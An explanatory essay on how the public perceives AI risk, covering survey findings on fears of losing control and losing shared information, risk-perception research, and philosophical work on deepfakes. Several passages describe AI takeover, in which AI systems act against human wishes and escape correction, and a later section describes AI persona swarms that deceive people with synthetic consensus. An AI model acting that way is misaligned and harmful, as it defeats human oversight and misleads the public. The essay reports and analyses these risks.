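# How the public understands AI risk: losing control and losing shared information

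## What people mean by losing control and losing shared information

People worry about many possible harms from artificial intelligence, from lost jobs to invaded privacy. Two somewhat broader fears are that people will lose the power to steer their own lives and societies, and that they will no longer be able to tell what is real. Researchers study both fears with surveys, interviews and experiments, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, and draw on older research on political communication and on how people judge risk.

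In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, American adults explained in their own words why they thought the risks of AI were high or low. One man in his sixties wrote, "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." A man in his thirties wrote that "AI can create misinformation a lot faster than people can."

People with quite different fears could agree with either sentence. Someone who worries about control might mean that he will have no say in how AI enters his own life, that governments and companies will stop needing people like him, or that the machines will eventually stop obeying anyone. Someone who worries about misinformation might expect to fall for a fake, to stop believing true reports, or to find that his neighbours get their facts from sources he has never heard of.

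### Losing control

Personal control is a person's ability to make, understand and reverse the decisions that shape their own life. Someone loses it when a bank uses a model to reject their loan application and no employee can explain why, or when they have relied on a chatbot for so long that they can no longer judge its advice. Each loss harms one person and may leave everyone else unaffected. A schoolteacher who answered Pew's question raised a similar concern about children's curiosity and critical thinking, which she described as human traits that "AI is slowly taking over from us".

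In gradual disempowerment, people across a whole society lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI instead of human work and consent. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary trends and incentives could bring this about without a hostile system or a single transformative advance in AI capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI risks by features such as intent and the number of agents involved. It classes gradual disempowerment as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any one event. It traces a pathway from capable AI to widespread use, then to people losing economically viable jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford basic needs.

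Takeover means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them, so the loss of control has a culprit. Much of the older writing on the subject, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and others, concerns systems that seize control rapidly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts that tradition with newer, gradual scenarios. A takeover can also be slow, provided that people can no longer correct the systems.

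These losses can occur separately. A society could undergo gradual disempowerment while each of its members felt fully in charge of their own affairs, because every step was a convenience that somebody chose. A person can also lose personal control to a system that its owner could still switch off at any time.

Policymakers have no settled vocabulary for these risks. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both define "loss of control", but they differ on which outcomes count and when to expect them. The 2026 edition of the safety report treats personal control separately. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, it classes threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, alongside effects on the job market, and discusses the risk of losing control in connection with autonomous systems.

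### Losing shared information

Shared information consists of the facts, records and trusted sources that people can all rely on even when they disagree. AI can damage it through synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say.

The most obvious harm is deception, when a person sees a fake and believes it. People can also make the opposite error and doubt what is true, because knowing that fakes exist may be enough for someone to dismiss genuine footage. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) is about such doubt, specifically how credible people find news from reliable sources once deepfakes are plausible and platforms have begun to flag them.

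Only a group can lack common sources. Two neighbours may each hold mostly true beliefs and doubt very little of what they read, yet share no newspaper, record or expert that could settle an argument between them. Researchers usually study this by measuring trust in sources. In *Perceived Risk and Trust in News Sources*, Zhang, Lou and Li used data from 300 people in China and 263 in South Korea. They linked perceived risk from deepfakes and AI misinformation to lower trust in news sources, through the extra searching that people do when they feel at risk.

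Measures often blur these distinctions. *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention* defines the perceived risk of AI misinformation as concern about factual errors, misleading content and uncertain authenticity. Someone with a high score could fear being fooled, distrust everything, or be tired of chatbot mistakes. The difference matters because a remedy for one of these conditions may worsen another. For example, a warning about deepfakes could make a reader harder to deceive but also quicker to reject a real photograph.

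### Framing and the wording of questions

How others have described AI to people partly determines which of these meanings they have in mind. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A frame need not do all four. The sentence about slow regulation does three of these, since it presents pace as the problem and sluggish institutions as the cause, and implies that faster rules are the remedy. The schoolteacher's remedy was for adults to go on teaching children to think for themselves, and did not involve regulation.

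Entman's best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, compared with 22 percent when the same option was described as 400 people dying. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text may have no effect on a reader who already holds firm ideas. Counts of frames in the news therefore describe coverage, not what readers believe. That applies to *Artificial intelligence, deepfakes, and wars* (2026), a study of the actors, threats and solutions in 308 newspaper articles on deepfakes from 19 countries.

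Survey questions also frame issues. Entman noted that most people answer with whatever considerations the question has just supplied. In his example, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. He saw that this makes it hard to know what the public "really" thinks, because there may be no neutral wording to compare the others with.

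Results also depend on whether a question is open or closed. An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed one offers a list or a scale. Pew used both, asking respondents to rate the risks of AI on a scale and then write down the main reason for their rating. A closed question about a particular fear measures how many people agree with it when prompted, while an open question measures how many think of it unprompted. The two can give very different figures for the same population, because people leave fears out of open answers that they would readily endorse in closed ones, and tick boxes for fears they had never considered.

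Researchers have to choose how to sort open-ended answers. One man told Pew that with faked likenesses and voices, innocent people could be "framed for doing or saying things they didn't do/say". Pew used his answer to illustrate worry about crime and other malicious uses, though it would fit nearly as well under worry about accurate information. The number of reasons each person may give also affects the totals. Pew asked for one main reason. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a set of interviews with users of its AI model, Claude, automated classifiers assigned each person one main wish but recorded every concern raised in the interview. A given fear will tend to look more common in a count like Anthropic's than in one like Pew's, even if the people in both feel the same way.

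Worry is also different from salience. Worry is how concerned people say they are when asked. Salience is how important an issue is to them compared with other issues, and it shows in what they bring up unprompted or change their vote over. (Entman used the word more narrowly, for how noticeable a piece of information is to an audience.) A person can choose "very worried" on a survey about AI and rarely think about the subject otherwise. Worry itself can include both a judgement that a harm is likely and severe and feelings such as fear. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* distinguishes the two, and people can have either without much of the other.

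### Dread and unfamiliarity

Expected deaths are a poor guide to which hazards frighten people. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants rated each item on nine scales. Five covered whether the risk is voluntary, whether it kills at once or later, whether scientists understand it, whether the people exposed to it understand it, and whether a careful person can avoid harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how often it is fatal.

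The ratings tended to rise and fall together in two clusters, which the researchers named dread risk and unknown risk. In Slovic's later work, dread risk covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants who judged risk were told to consider the risk of dying, but they still rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, which kill and injure far more people every year. The average scores were 64 and 50, on a scale that set the least risky item at 10. The ranking of the 30 items had hardly changed since the 1970s. Dread had more influence than in the original study, and it now depended more on whether people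 could choose or control their exposure.

The dread factor has held up better than the unknown factor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, and found one dominant dimension that resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. Newness and lack of knowledge did not form a clear dimension of their own. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people using a revised list that included modern items such as fake news on the internet. Both factors appeared in the averaged ratings, but individuals' answers fitted the pattern only modestly. The two factors therefore describe how a population ranks hazards much more reliably than how any one person thinks about them.

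Fears about AI would plausibly score high on these scales. Takeover closely fits the definition of dread because it would be uncontrollable, involuntary and possibly fatal to very large numbers of people at once. It is also new, so there are no past cases from which to calculate expected deaths. Gradual disempowerment would rate lower on catastrophe and higher on the unknown, since its effects are slow and no single event reveals them. Personal control is closest to what the researchers' control scale measures, which is whether someone can avoid harm by "personal skill or diligence". The loss of shared information ought to score highest on unfamiliarity, because a good fake is designed to go unnoticed and people who believe one do not know they have been fooled. Few people expect to die from this loss, but they cannot easily opt out of it.

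That is an inference from the scales, and the closest direct measurement complicates it. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards, including generative AI, malware, phishing and identity theft. Generative AI was the only one rated high on both dread and unknown risk. Yet the same workers rated its overall riskiness near the bottom, along with ordinary internet browsing. Across the hazards, riskiness tracked dread but was only weakly related to unfamiliarity. The questionnaire described generative AI as software like ChatGPT that produces text and images, so the workers were rating a tool that many of them could have used themselves, and they probably weren't thinking about AI takeover. Still, the result is a reason not to treat unfamiliarity as fear.

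### How societies amplify risk

A hazard's features alone cannot explain why one accident dominates the news for months while a deadlier one disappears. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) proposed that signals about a hazard pass through a chain of "amplification stations": scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies, friends and co-workers. Each station selects some signals, strengthens or weakens them, attaches values to them and passes them on. The outcome depends on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what symbols it carries. Open disagreement among experts tends to make the public less sure that anyone understands the hazard. Repeated stories draw attention to one risk and away from others, so an issue can become more prominent even when the danger hasn't changed.

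The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant probably killed nobody, but it devastated the plant's owner, brought in stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors around the world. Amplification can also work in reverse. Kasperson and colleagues listed smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious hazards that attracted little public interest. They rejected the idea of a true risk that society then distorts, so they did not use "amplified" to mean "exaggerated".

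Signal value, meaning what an event seems to warn of, connects this with dread and unfamiliarity. A train wreck may kill many people but disturb few beyond their families and friends, because people understand trains. A small mishap in an unfamiliar system can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. Kasperson and colleagues listed resignations "in conscience" by regulators or company officials among the events with high signal value, since the public may conclude that managers are hiding something.

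Researchers have since applied the framework to AI. Yao and Xi (2026), in *Where Risk Travels*, used it to study 811 users of generative AI in mainland China. They treated hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as signals of risk and related them to how people saw the media and the government. Tsetsura, Murtuza and colleagues applied the framework to the regulation of deepfakes in the G7 countries. The volume of coverage has also grown. According to MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026), which uses a crowdsourced database of media reports, records of people using AI for disinformation and scams rose from 20 in 2022 to 211 in 2025. These figures count reports, and the harm itself may have grown faster or more slowly.

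Kasperson and colleagues called their framework "fledgling", and it explains public reactions better than it predicts them. It also does not quite fit the fear of losing shared information, because warnings about deepfakes reach people mainly through the news media and friends, the same sources that the warnings give people reason to doubt.

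## How people describe AI risk in their own words

Since 2025, several organisations have asked large numbers of people open-ended questions about AI, mostly in US-only surveys. Their results look rather different at first, partly because they asked different questions. One asked why the risks are high, another in what ways AI is unsafe, a third what could spoil the future people want from AI, and a fourth what people would tell the heads of the biggest AI companies.

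### Abilities, information and control

In September 2025 Pew Research Center reported that 57 percent of US adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. When Pew asked those people for their main reason, the most common answer, at 27 percent, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think critically. Another 18 percent cited harm to accurate information, 17 percent doubted people's ability to control AI, and 11 percent feared crime and other malicious uses.

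These percentages cover only the 57 percent of adults who rated the risks as high. The 17 percent of that group who gave loss of control as their main reason are about 10 percent of all adults (0.17 × 57 = 9.7). The same calculation gives about 10 percent for accurate information and 15 percent for lost abilities. Many more Americans may share each worry, because Pew asked for only one main reason and did not ask the 26 percent who rated the risks as medium.

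The leading answer is largely about personal control, though the people who give it rarely use the word. One woman in her thirties wrote that much of humanity tends to take "the path of least resistance", and that overcoming hardship is "essential to forming our character". The people she describes give up the effort by choice. When Pew asked people why they rated AI's benefits as low, about a third gave the same reason.

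Pew's control category covers whether people collectively can keep AI in check. Pew illustrated it with an answer about society being too slow to regulate AI. Because the category combines worries about weak rules with worries about AI not following human instructions, its 17 percent figure doesn't show how many people had an AI takeover in mind.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) separates concerns about losing control from concerns about losing shared information. Civiqs, an online polling company, asked members of its US panel, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It used AI to help sort 4,565 typed answers into 11 categories, had staff review the sorting, and weighted the results to match registered voters. Anyone who gave several concerns was counted once, under the one they expressed most strongly. The largest category was misinformation, mistakes and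 false output (21 percent), followed by malicious use (14), lack of control and regulation (12), dependence and loss of critical thinking (11) and job losses (9). Deepfakes and impersonation drew 8 percent, as did AI becoming autonomous, which Civiqs also called the "Terminator scenario".

The question assumes that AI is unsafe, and Civiqs left out the small number of people who disagreed or seemed unsure. The 11 shares add up to 100 percent, so they are percentages of the people who named a danger, not of all voters.

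The top category combines two separate complaints. One respondent wrote, "AI has given me incorrect information on several occasions," which is about a faulty product. Another thought it "too easy to spread misinformation", which is about what everybody else will come to believe. Deepfakes have their own category, where one person predicted, "We will lose the ability to tell if something is real or AI." Some worries about propaganda fall under malicious use. These categories therefore can't give a single figure for the fear of losing shared information. The 8 percent for deepfakes alone is too low, but adding the top category brings it to 29 percent, which is too high.

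The answers about control fall into two clearer groups. People who complained about a lack of regulation were worried about other people, mainly companies chasing profit. One asked, "Who is monitoring the experts who are putting in the coding for the software?" People in the Terminator category feared the machines. Many of them mentioned the film or Skynet, its computer system, and one wrote that "we will serve it, or it will get rid of us".

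### What people who use AI worry about

By far the largest set of answers comes from Anthropic. For a week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude set up as an interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. The interviewer asked what they would have AI do if they could "wave a magic wand", and later whether AI might develop in ways that went against that wish or their values. Classifiers built on Claude then labelled every concern people raised, an average of 2.3 per person.

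Unreliability came up most often (26.7 percent), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3) and autonomy and agency (21.9). Next were cognitive atrophy, or losing skills and critical thinking through over-reliance (16.3), weak governance (14.7) and misinformation (13.6). Existential risk, which included uncontrollable or misaligned AI as well as extinction, ranked last of the 13 main concerns at 6.7 percent. About 11 percent of people had no concerns.

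The autonomy label covered AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and people having to use AI whether they like it or not. A student in Japan told the interviewer that even the answer they had just given did not "feel like my own opinion". A lawyer in Israel who saves time by having AI review contracts wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" People who benefit from AI have these fears too, and those who valued emotional support from it were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

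Some of the fear comes from experience. Of the people who discussed cognitive atrophy, 46 percent had seen it firsthand. Educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average participant to report seeing it, presumably because they see it in their students. Tradespeople hardly ever reported it, although many of them were learning from AI. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people have chosen to learn, and that people in institutions more often use it as a shortcut.

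The meaning of "control" also varied by region, with people in East Asia thinking more about what AI does to the person using it and Western users more about who runs it. In East Asia, cognitive atrophy (18 percent) and loss of meaning (13 percent) stood out, while worries about governance and surveillance were less common than in any other region. North Americans mentioned governance more often (18 percent), and Western Europeans mentioned surveillance and privacy more often (17 percent).

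Anthropic's labels have the same problem with information as Civiqs's categories. Anthropic illustrated its misinformation label with an American's complaint that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong imposes a "fact-check tax". That complaint is about unreliability and has little to do with deepfakes or propaganda, which the label was also supposed to cover.

A smaller study helps explain why mistakes rank so high. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025, 93 percent of whom already used generative AI. When participants explained their opinion of what the technology can do, the flaws they mentioned most were hallucination (15.3 percent) and poor output (10.5 percent). On its impact, they mentioned job losses (12.8 percent), environmental harm (11.6 percent) and lost creativity or critical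 thinking (10.4 percent), while 42.9 percent had only good things to say.

Each participant then read one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for recipes. Half of the participants read only about the request and had to imagine what might go wrong. The other half also read about Waso's failure, which in this example was suggesting a recipe containing nuts. Everyone then described a possible consequence. Given a specific situation, people thought of physical, financial and civil liberties harms as well as the social ones they had started with. They tended to name the same harms for the same situation whether or not they had read about the failure.

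Unprompted answers therefore understate what people can recognise as a danger. Even with the scenarios, participants seldom mentioned malicious use or the way companies gather data. Li and colleagues think users notice the failures they run into themselves, and a bad answer on the screen is much easier to notice than a decision made inside a company. If that is right, respondents would be especially unlikely to mention an AI takeover when asked an open question, since none of them has lived through one.

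### Longer conversations

A typed answer to a survey question may be a single sentence. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,184 American adults at greater length, asking each up to 12 questions. The first question was what they would want to say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and later questions depended on their replies. The participants chose to take part, and YouGov does not present them as representative of the country.

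YouGov used software to identify 13 themes in its interviews. The most common was practical, everyday use, which came up in 63 percent of interviews, and people were mostly positive about it. The second most common was information integrity and bias, which covered accuracy, bias, synthetic media and labelling. People were fairly negative about it, with an average sentiment of 3.5 out of 10. On this theme, YouGov quoted a man aged 35 to 44 who wanted companies to explain how AI makes decisions and users to know when they are dealing with it. These changes would, in effect, give people more control over the information they receive.

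British focus groups connected the two fears more explicitly. Diffusion.Au's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, the UK AI Compass project's report, draws partly on five online groups held in April 2026. The researchers used what 48 participants had said to trace how each moved from a concrete thing, such as ChatGPT, to what it does, how that feels and finally what is at stake. One route went from AI, ChatGPT and robots performing surgery to "machines outrunning us" and "can't tell what's real", then to dread and exhaustion, and finally to "agency over my life". For the people who talked this way, being unable to tell what is real was one way of losing control of their lives.

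This evidence is only suggestive. One researcher coded the transcripts, with Claude as a cross-check, and kept any link that came up at least three times and from at least two people. The resulting map can show that some people connect the two fears, but not how many.

### Brains, machines, monsters and fakes

People sometimes find it easier to compare a technology to something else than to state an opinion about it, and the comparison may affect what they want done. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who thought of crime as a virus infecting their city preferred rehabilitation, while those who thought of it as a beast preying on the city were keener on punishment.

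In late 2025 Diffusion.Au asked 2,911 UK adults how they would describe AI, including what it might mean for everyone, to a friend who knew little about it. It could code 2,758 of the answers. The most common images were a body or mind, usually a brain (23.8 percent), and a machine or tool (21.9 percent). Another 10.8 percent pictured AI as mythical, meaning supernatural, from science fiction or beyond human control, and 8.2 percent pictured it as fake. Women used the mythical and fake images more than men did. Among people aged 55 and over, 14.9 percent described AI as fake, compared with 4.1 percent of those under 25.

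Only some of the answers that describe AI as mythical fit a fear of takeover, and only some that describe it as fake fit a fear of losing shared information. One person wrote, "You're playing with fire. Terminator," which does suggest fear of takeover. But "It is not sentient. Yet." is closer to wait-and-see, and "Unreal imitations of everything!" could be about deepfakes or about a program that only pretends to think. Diffusion.Au takes the fake image to mean something like "AI is nonsense pretending to be clever". The question was also about what AI is, so a person could answer "a computer brain" and be terrified of it.

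Politicians and other prominent speakers used quite different images from the public. Diffusion.Au compared the public's answers with 465 metaphors from sources such as parliamentary debates, statements by executives, civil service material and academic writing. About 19 percent of these metaphors presented AI as a journey and about 6 percent as a race. Only 2.3 percent of the public described AI as a journey, and almost nobody described it as a race. The setting explains some of this large gap. A minister giving a speech is arguing for a policy, but the same minister might well compare AI to a brain when explaining it to a friend.

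The reverse comparison is weaker. Around 8 percent of the public used images of power and status, while none of the 465 did. Diffusion.Au concludes that the public sees AI mainly as a question of who holds power. But one of its examples of these images is a person who said that AI is like having "a digital assistant, or junior helper". That person was describing a helpful subordinate and does not sound worried about who holds power.

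Americans used friendlier metaphors a few years earlier. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and give a reason, and collected 11,790 usable answers. They used software to group the answers by meaning into 50 clusters, then merged these by hand into 20 dominant metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

The team then used language models to score every answer. For human-likeness, a model estimated how naturally "he" or "she" would replace "AI" in the sentence, compared with "it". "He is a teacher" is more likely than "It is a teacher", so calling AI a teacher counted as describing it as human-like. A related method scored warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy the comparison sounded. Over the period, the average human-likeness score rose by 34 percent and the average warmth score by 41 percent, which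 does not mean that 41 percent more people felt warmly. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how much people trusted AI, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

This need not conflict with the later surveys. The series ended in August 2024, a year before Pew and Civiqs published their results, and the question was about how AI works, not what it might do to society. People can also like a chatbot and worry about its future effects. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI that seemed warm, so seeing AI as warmer might even accompany a loss of personal control.

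### When AI asks the questions and sorts the answers

Civiqs, YouGov and Anthropic all used AI to sort what people had said. Reading 80,000 interviews by hand would take too long, and a model at least applies the same instructions to each one. But it still makes mistakes, which matter most for rare answers. For a different study, of conversations from April 2025, Anthropic adjusted its instructions until Claude and human labellers agreed more than 80 percent of the time. That may be accurate enough to rank common topics. But if a classifier wrongly found existential risk in just 3 percent of the interviews that never mentioned it, those errors would make up over two-fifths of the 6.7 percent that Anthropic reported. Missed mentions would lower the figure.

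The instructions given to a classifier can change a result more than its errors do. Anthropic's classifiers found that 26.7 percent of people mentioned unreliability in their answers to the question about concerns, but the share was 37 percent when the classifiers searched whole interviews for unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions. The share for cognitive atrophy barely changed, from 16.3 to 17 percent. Both ways of counting are defensible, and a headline could use either.

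An AI interviewer can also influence what people say, because it decides what to ask next. Before a trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic staff gave the model their research goals, some hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing (Anthropic, 2025). The model drafted a plan, people edited it, and the model then improvised within it. A human interviewer who knows the hypotheses can steer a conversation without meaning to, and a model might do the same in thousands of interviews. A theme can also appear in a transcript because the interviewer pursued it with follow-up questions.

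Participants in the 81,000 interviews knew they were talking to Anthropic's model. The interviewer introduced itself as "an AI interviewer from Anthropic", according to a transcript that one participant published in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Some people may have held back criticism of the company out of politeness. Others may have used the conversation to complain about the product, which would help to explain why errors, excessive caution and flattery are three of the 13 main concerns. Who took part probably matters more than either of these effects. People who think that building such systems is reckless are less likely to have a Claude account, so the sample may well understate existential worry. Anthropic acknowledges that its participants had already found AI worth using, and that asking for their hopes first may have made them dwell on the positive.

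People may also hand over more of their work to AI than they think, in which case their own accounts would understate the loss of personal control. In the trial with professionals, 65 percent described AI's main role as working alongside them and 35 percent as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's records of Claude use showed a nearly even split, 47 percent to 49 percent. The comparison is weak evidence, because these were different groups of people and some users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends.

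Studies without AI interviewers do not entirely avoid the problem, because respondents can use AI too. Cheng and colleagues disabled copying and pasting but still threw out 276 metaphors that looked too much like ChatGPT's.

### How often takeover comes up

The open-ended studies found fear of takeover or something close to it at 6.7 percent in Anthropic's interviews, 8 percent in Civiqs's survey and 20 percent in YouGov's interviews. Putting these figures in date order does not show that the fear is spreading.

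YouGov's figure is higher at least partly because its theme, "Long term existential risk", included AI as a weapon, shifts in power and large-scale harm of any kind, as well as AI that escapes human control. The man whom YouGov quoted under this heading said that AI would probably change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, but he did not mention AI escaping human control. YouGov also counted every theme that a person raised in up to 12 exchanges, whereas Civiqs allowed one per person. In addition, YouGov invited people to address the heads of AI companies and prompted them to consider their hopes and concerns for the future, which encourages people to think about large-scale effects. Those who raised the theme did so nearly six times each on average, and it had the lowest sentiment score of any theme.

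Despite these differences, people mention the everyday senses of both fears more often than takeover. In Civiqs's survey, poor regulation and dependence together made up 23 percent of answers, nearly three times the share for autonomous AI. In Anthropic's interviews, autonomy and agency alone came up more than three times as often as existential risk, and misinformation came up twice as often. Even with YouGov's broad definition, more people mentioned the integrity of information than takeover. If everyone in Pew's control category meant takeover, which is very unlikely, they would still be only about a tenth of American adults. Takeover was not a common answer in Li and colleagues' survey either, although their coding scheme was developed from publicly reported incidents and may have left little room for it.

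People who don't mention AI takeover when answering an open-ended question may still say it worries them when a pollster asks about it directly. But the dangers that come to mind most easily probably affect how they interpret a warning about takeover. When they hear that humanity could lose control of AI, many will think first of an unregulated company or a pupil who has stopped trying.

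## Two views of the threat to shared information

The Civiqs respondent who predicted that people would lose the ability to tell what is real was repeating a warning almost as old as deepfakes. Amateurs on Reddit were swapping celebrities' faces into pornography by late 2017. In 2018 the technologist Aviv Ovadya warned of an "infopocalypse", in which fakes would swamp the channels people rely on for facts. The journalist Charlie Warzel wrote that year about "reality apathy", in which people see so many fakes that they stop trying to work out what is true. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, treats both phrases as part of a story about a coming collapse of knowledge, and thinks the story is mostly wrong.

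People who take the warning seriously think synthetic media damages a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they help maintain it. Someone who has never filmed anything still benefits when the people around them know they might be on camera.

### How recordings keep people honest

Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) starts from the fact that people learn much of what they know from what others tell them. Relying on their word is reasonable partly because liars and careless talkers risk their reputations, and recordings raise that risk.

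Sometimes a recording exposes a lie. Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't identify the voice because he only ever heard his own "through my own body", but he soon had to resign.

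Rini gives more weight to an effect that recordings have even when nobody plays them. People who describe a public event know that somebody may have filmed it, which gives them a reason to be accurate even if they are not especially honest. She calls this an epistemic backstop ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge). It applies to public events more than private life, since most people don't expect anyone to record them at home.

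A recording can only do this job if it counts for more than another person's word. Rini once saw a painting of a temple in Sicily that she had visited, and thought it looked wrong. A photograph showed that the painter had rearranged the view to make a better picture. The painting was in effect the painter's testimony, while the photograph was closer to seeing the temple. Once everyone knows that videos are easy to fake, a video becomes more like the painting. It is only as reliable as whoever supplied it, so it can no longer settle an argument between witnesses.

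For this reason Rini expects the worst harm to come from "backstop crises" rather than from people believing fakes. A backstop crisis is a public row in which a politician dismisses a damaging recording and nobody can prove that it is genuine. The doubt would often be reasonable. Rini is no fan of Donald Trump, but she wrote that she would seriously doubt a tape of him colluding with Russian intelligence, because plenty of people would have a motive to fake one. She argues that after enough of these rows, people would have less reason to speak carefully, and strangers would have less reason to believe them.

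Photoshop is an obvious difficulty for this argument, because people have known for decades that photographs are easy to alter and still mostly believe each other. Rini's best reply is that video has helped keep photographs credible. When a picture from 2019 seemed to show Joe Biden sucking his wife's finger at a rally, for example, a journalist went looking for footage of the same moment. If people stop trusting video, they can no longer rely on it to check photographs.

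She also points out that it used to be very hard to fake a second recording at short notice. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and said that no camera there had captured it. Reporters then found two videos of the grab, shot from different angles. If fakes had been easy to make, the campaign could have dismissed both videos.

The weakest part of the argument is its account of the past. Rini suspects that people give false accounts less often than they did before recording was widespread, but she offers examples from politics and no measurements. If recordings never did much to keep ordinary people honest, losing them would do less harm than she fears.

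### How much a video tells you

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that recordings are a special kind of evidence. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, disagree with him about the danger but set out his measure clearly. Call the event S and the video R. The video carries information about the event to the extent that this ratio is greater than 1:

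P(R | S) / P(R | not-S)

The top number in the ratio is the chance of such a video appearing if the event happened. The bottom number is the chance of it appearing if the event did not happen, and fakes raise that chance.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain politician took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a video of the bribe appears. If such a video is 50 times more likely to exist if the bribe happened than if it didn't, the viewer should multiply the odds by 50. This gives odds of 50 to 9, a probability of 50/59, or about 85 percent. If fakes have reduced that factor from 50 to 3, the same video gives odds of only 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent, and the viewer should think the politician is probably innocent.

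An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accusations are true, and videos turn up for half of the true accusations and one in 100 of the false ones. That makes 50 genuine videos and 9 fakes. If fakes become easy to make and turn up for one in six of the false accusations, there will be 150 fakes and still 50 genuine videos. Viewers who trust every video will then be wrong three times out of four, while those who become more skeptical will stop believing the 50 genuine videos too.

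The ratio also depends on the viewer. An expert who could spot nine out of ten of those fakes, and never rejected a genuine video, would be left with 50 real videos and 15 fakes, and could be 77 percent confident in each one. Detection can therefore restore much of what fakes take away, though Fallis has since described it to Northeastern Global News as an arms race. In 2019 he told Axios, for *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, that cheap fakes could make videos "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". People who still believe genuine videos may also lose knowledge, since Harris argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can weaken a person's grounds for a true belief enough that it no longer counts as knowledge.

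### Fake people

A newer version of the warning is about who seems to be speaking. In January 2026, 22 researchers and public figures, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa, published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* in *Science* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). They describe AI swarms as groups of AI-run personas that keep their identities over time, work towards a common goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. One operator could plant a story in many unconnected communities, have each persona word it differently, and then have the personas agree with one another. The authors call the result "synthetic consensus".

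Older bot networks were cruder than AI swarms. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that a swarm behaves "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism". People can reasonably take agreement among strangers as a sign that something is true only if the strangers made up their minds separately. Newton, in *Malicious AI swarms could hijack democracy and may even go unnoticed*, quotes the warning that this independence is lost once one operator can speak "through thousands of masks".

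Fallis's arithmetic helps explain the damage. Three independent witnesses, each three times as likely to report the bribe if it happened as if it did not, would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the viewer's estimate from 10 percent to 75 percent. If one operator invented all three, the second and third reports add nothing, and the viewer should stop at 25 percent. This deception needs no synthetic video, so a tool that detects altered footage would not catch it. But the *Science* paper forecasts what swarms could do and does not measure harm they have already caused.

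### An old problem with a social solution

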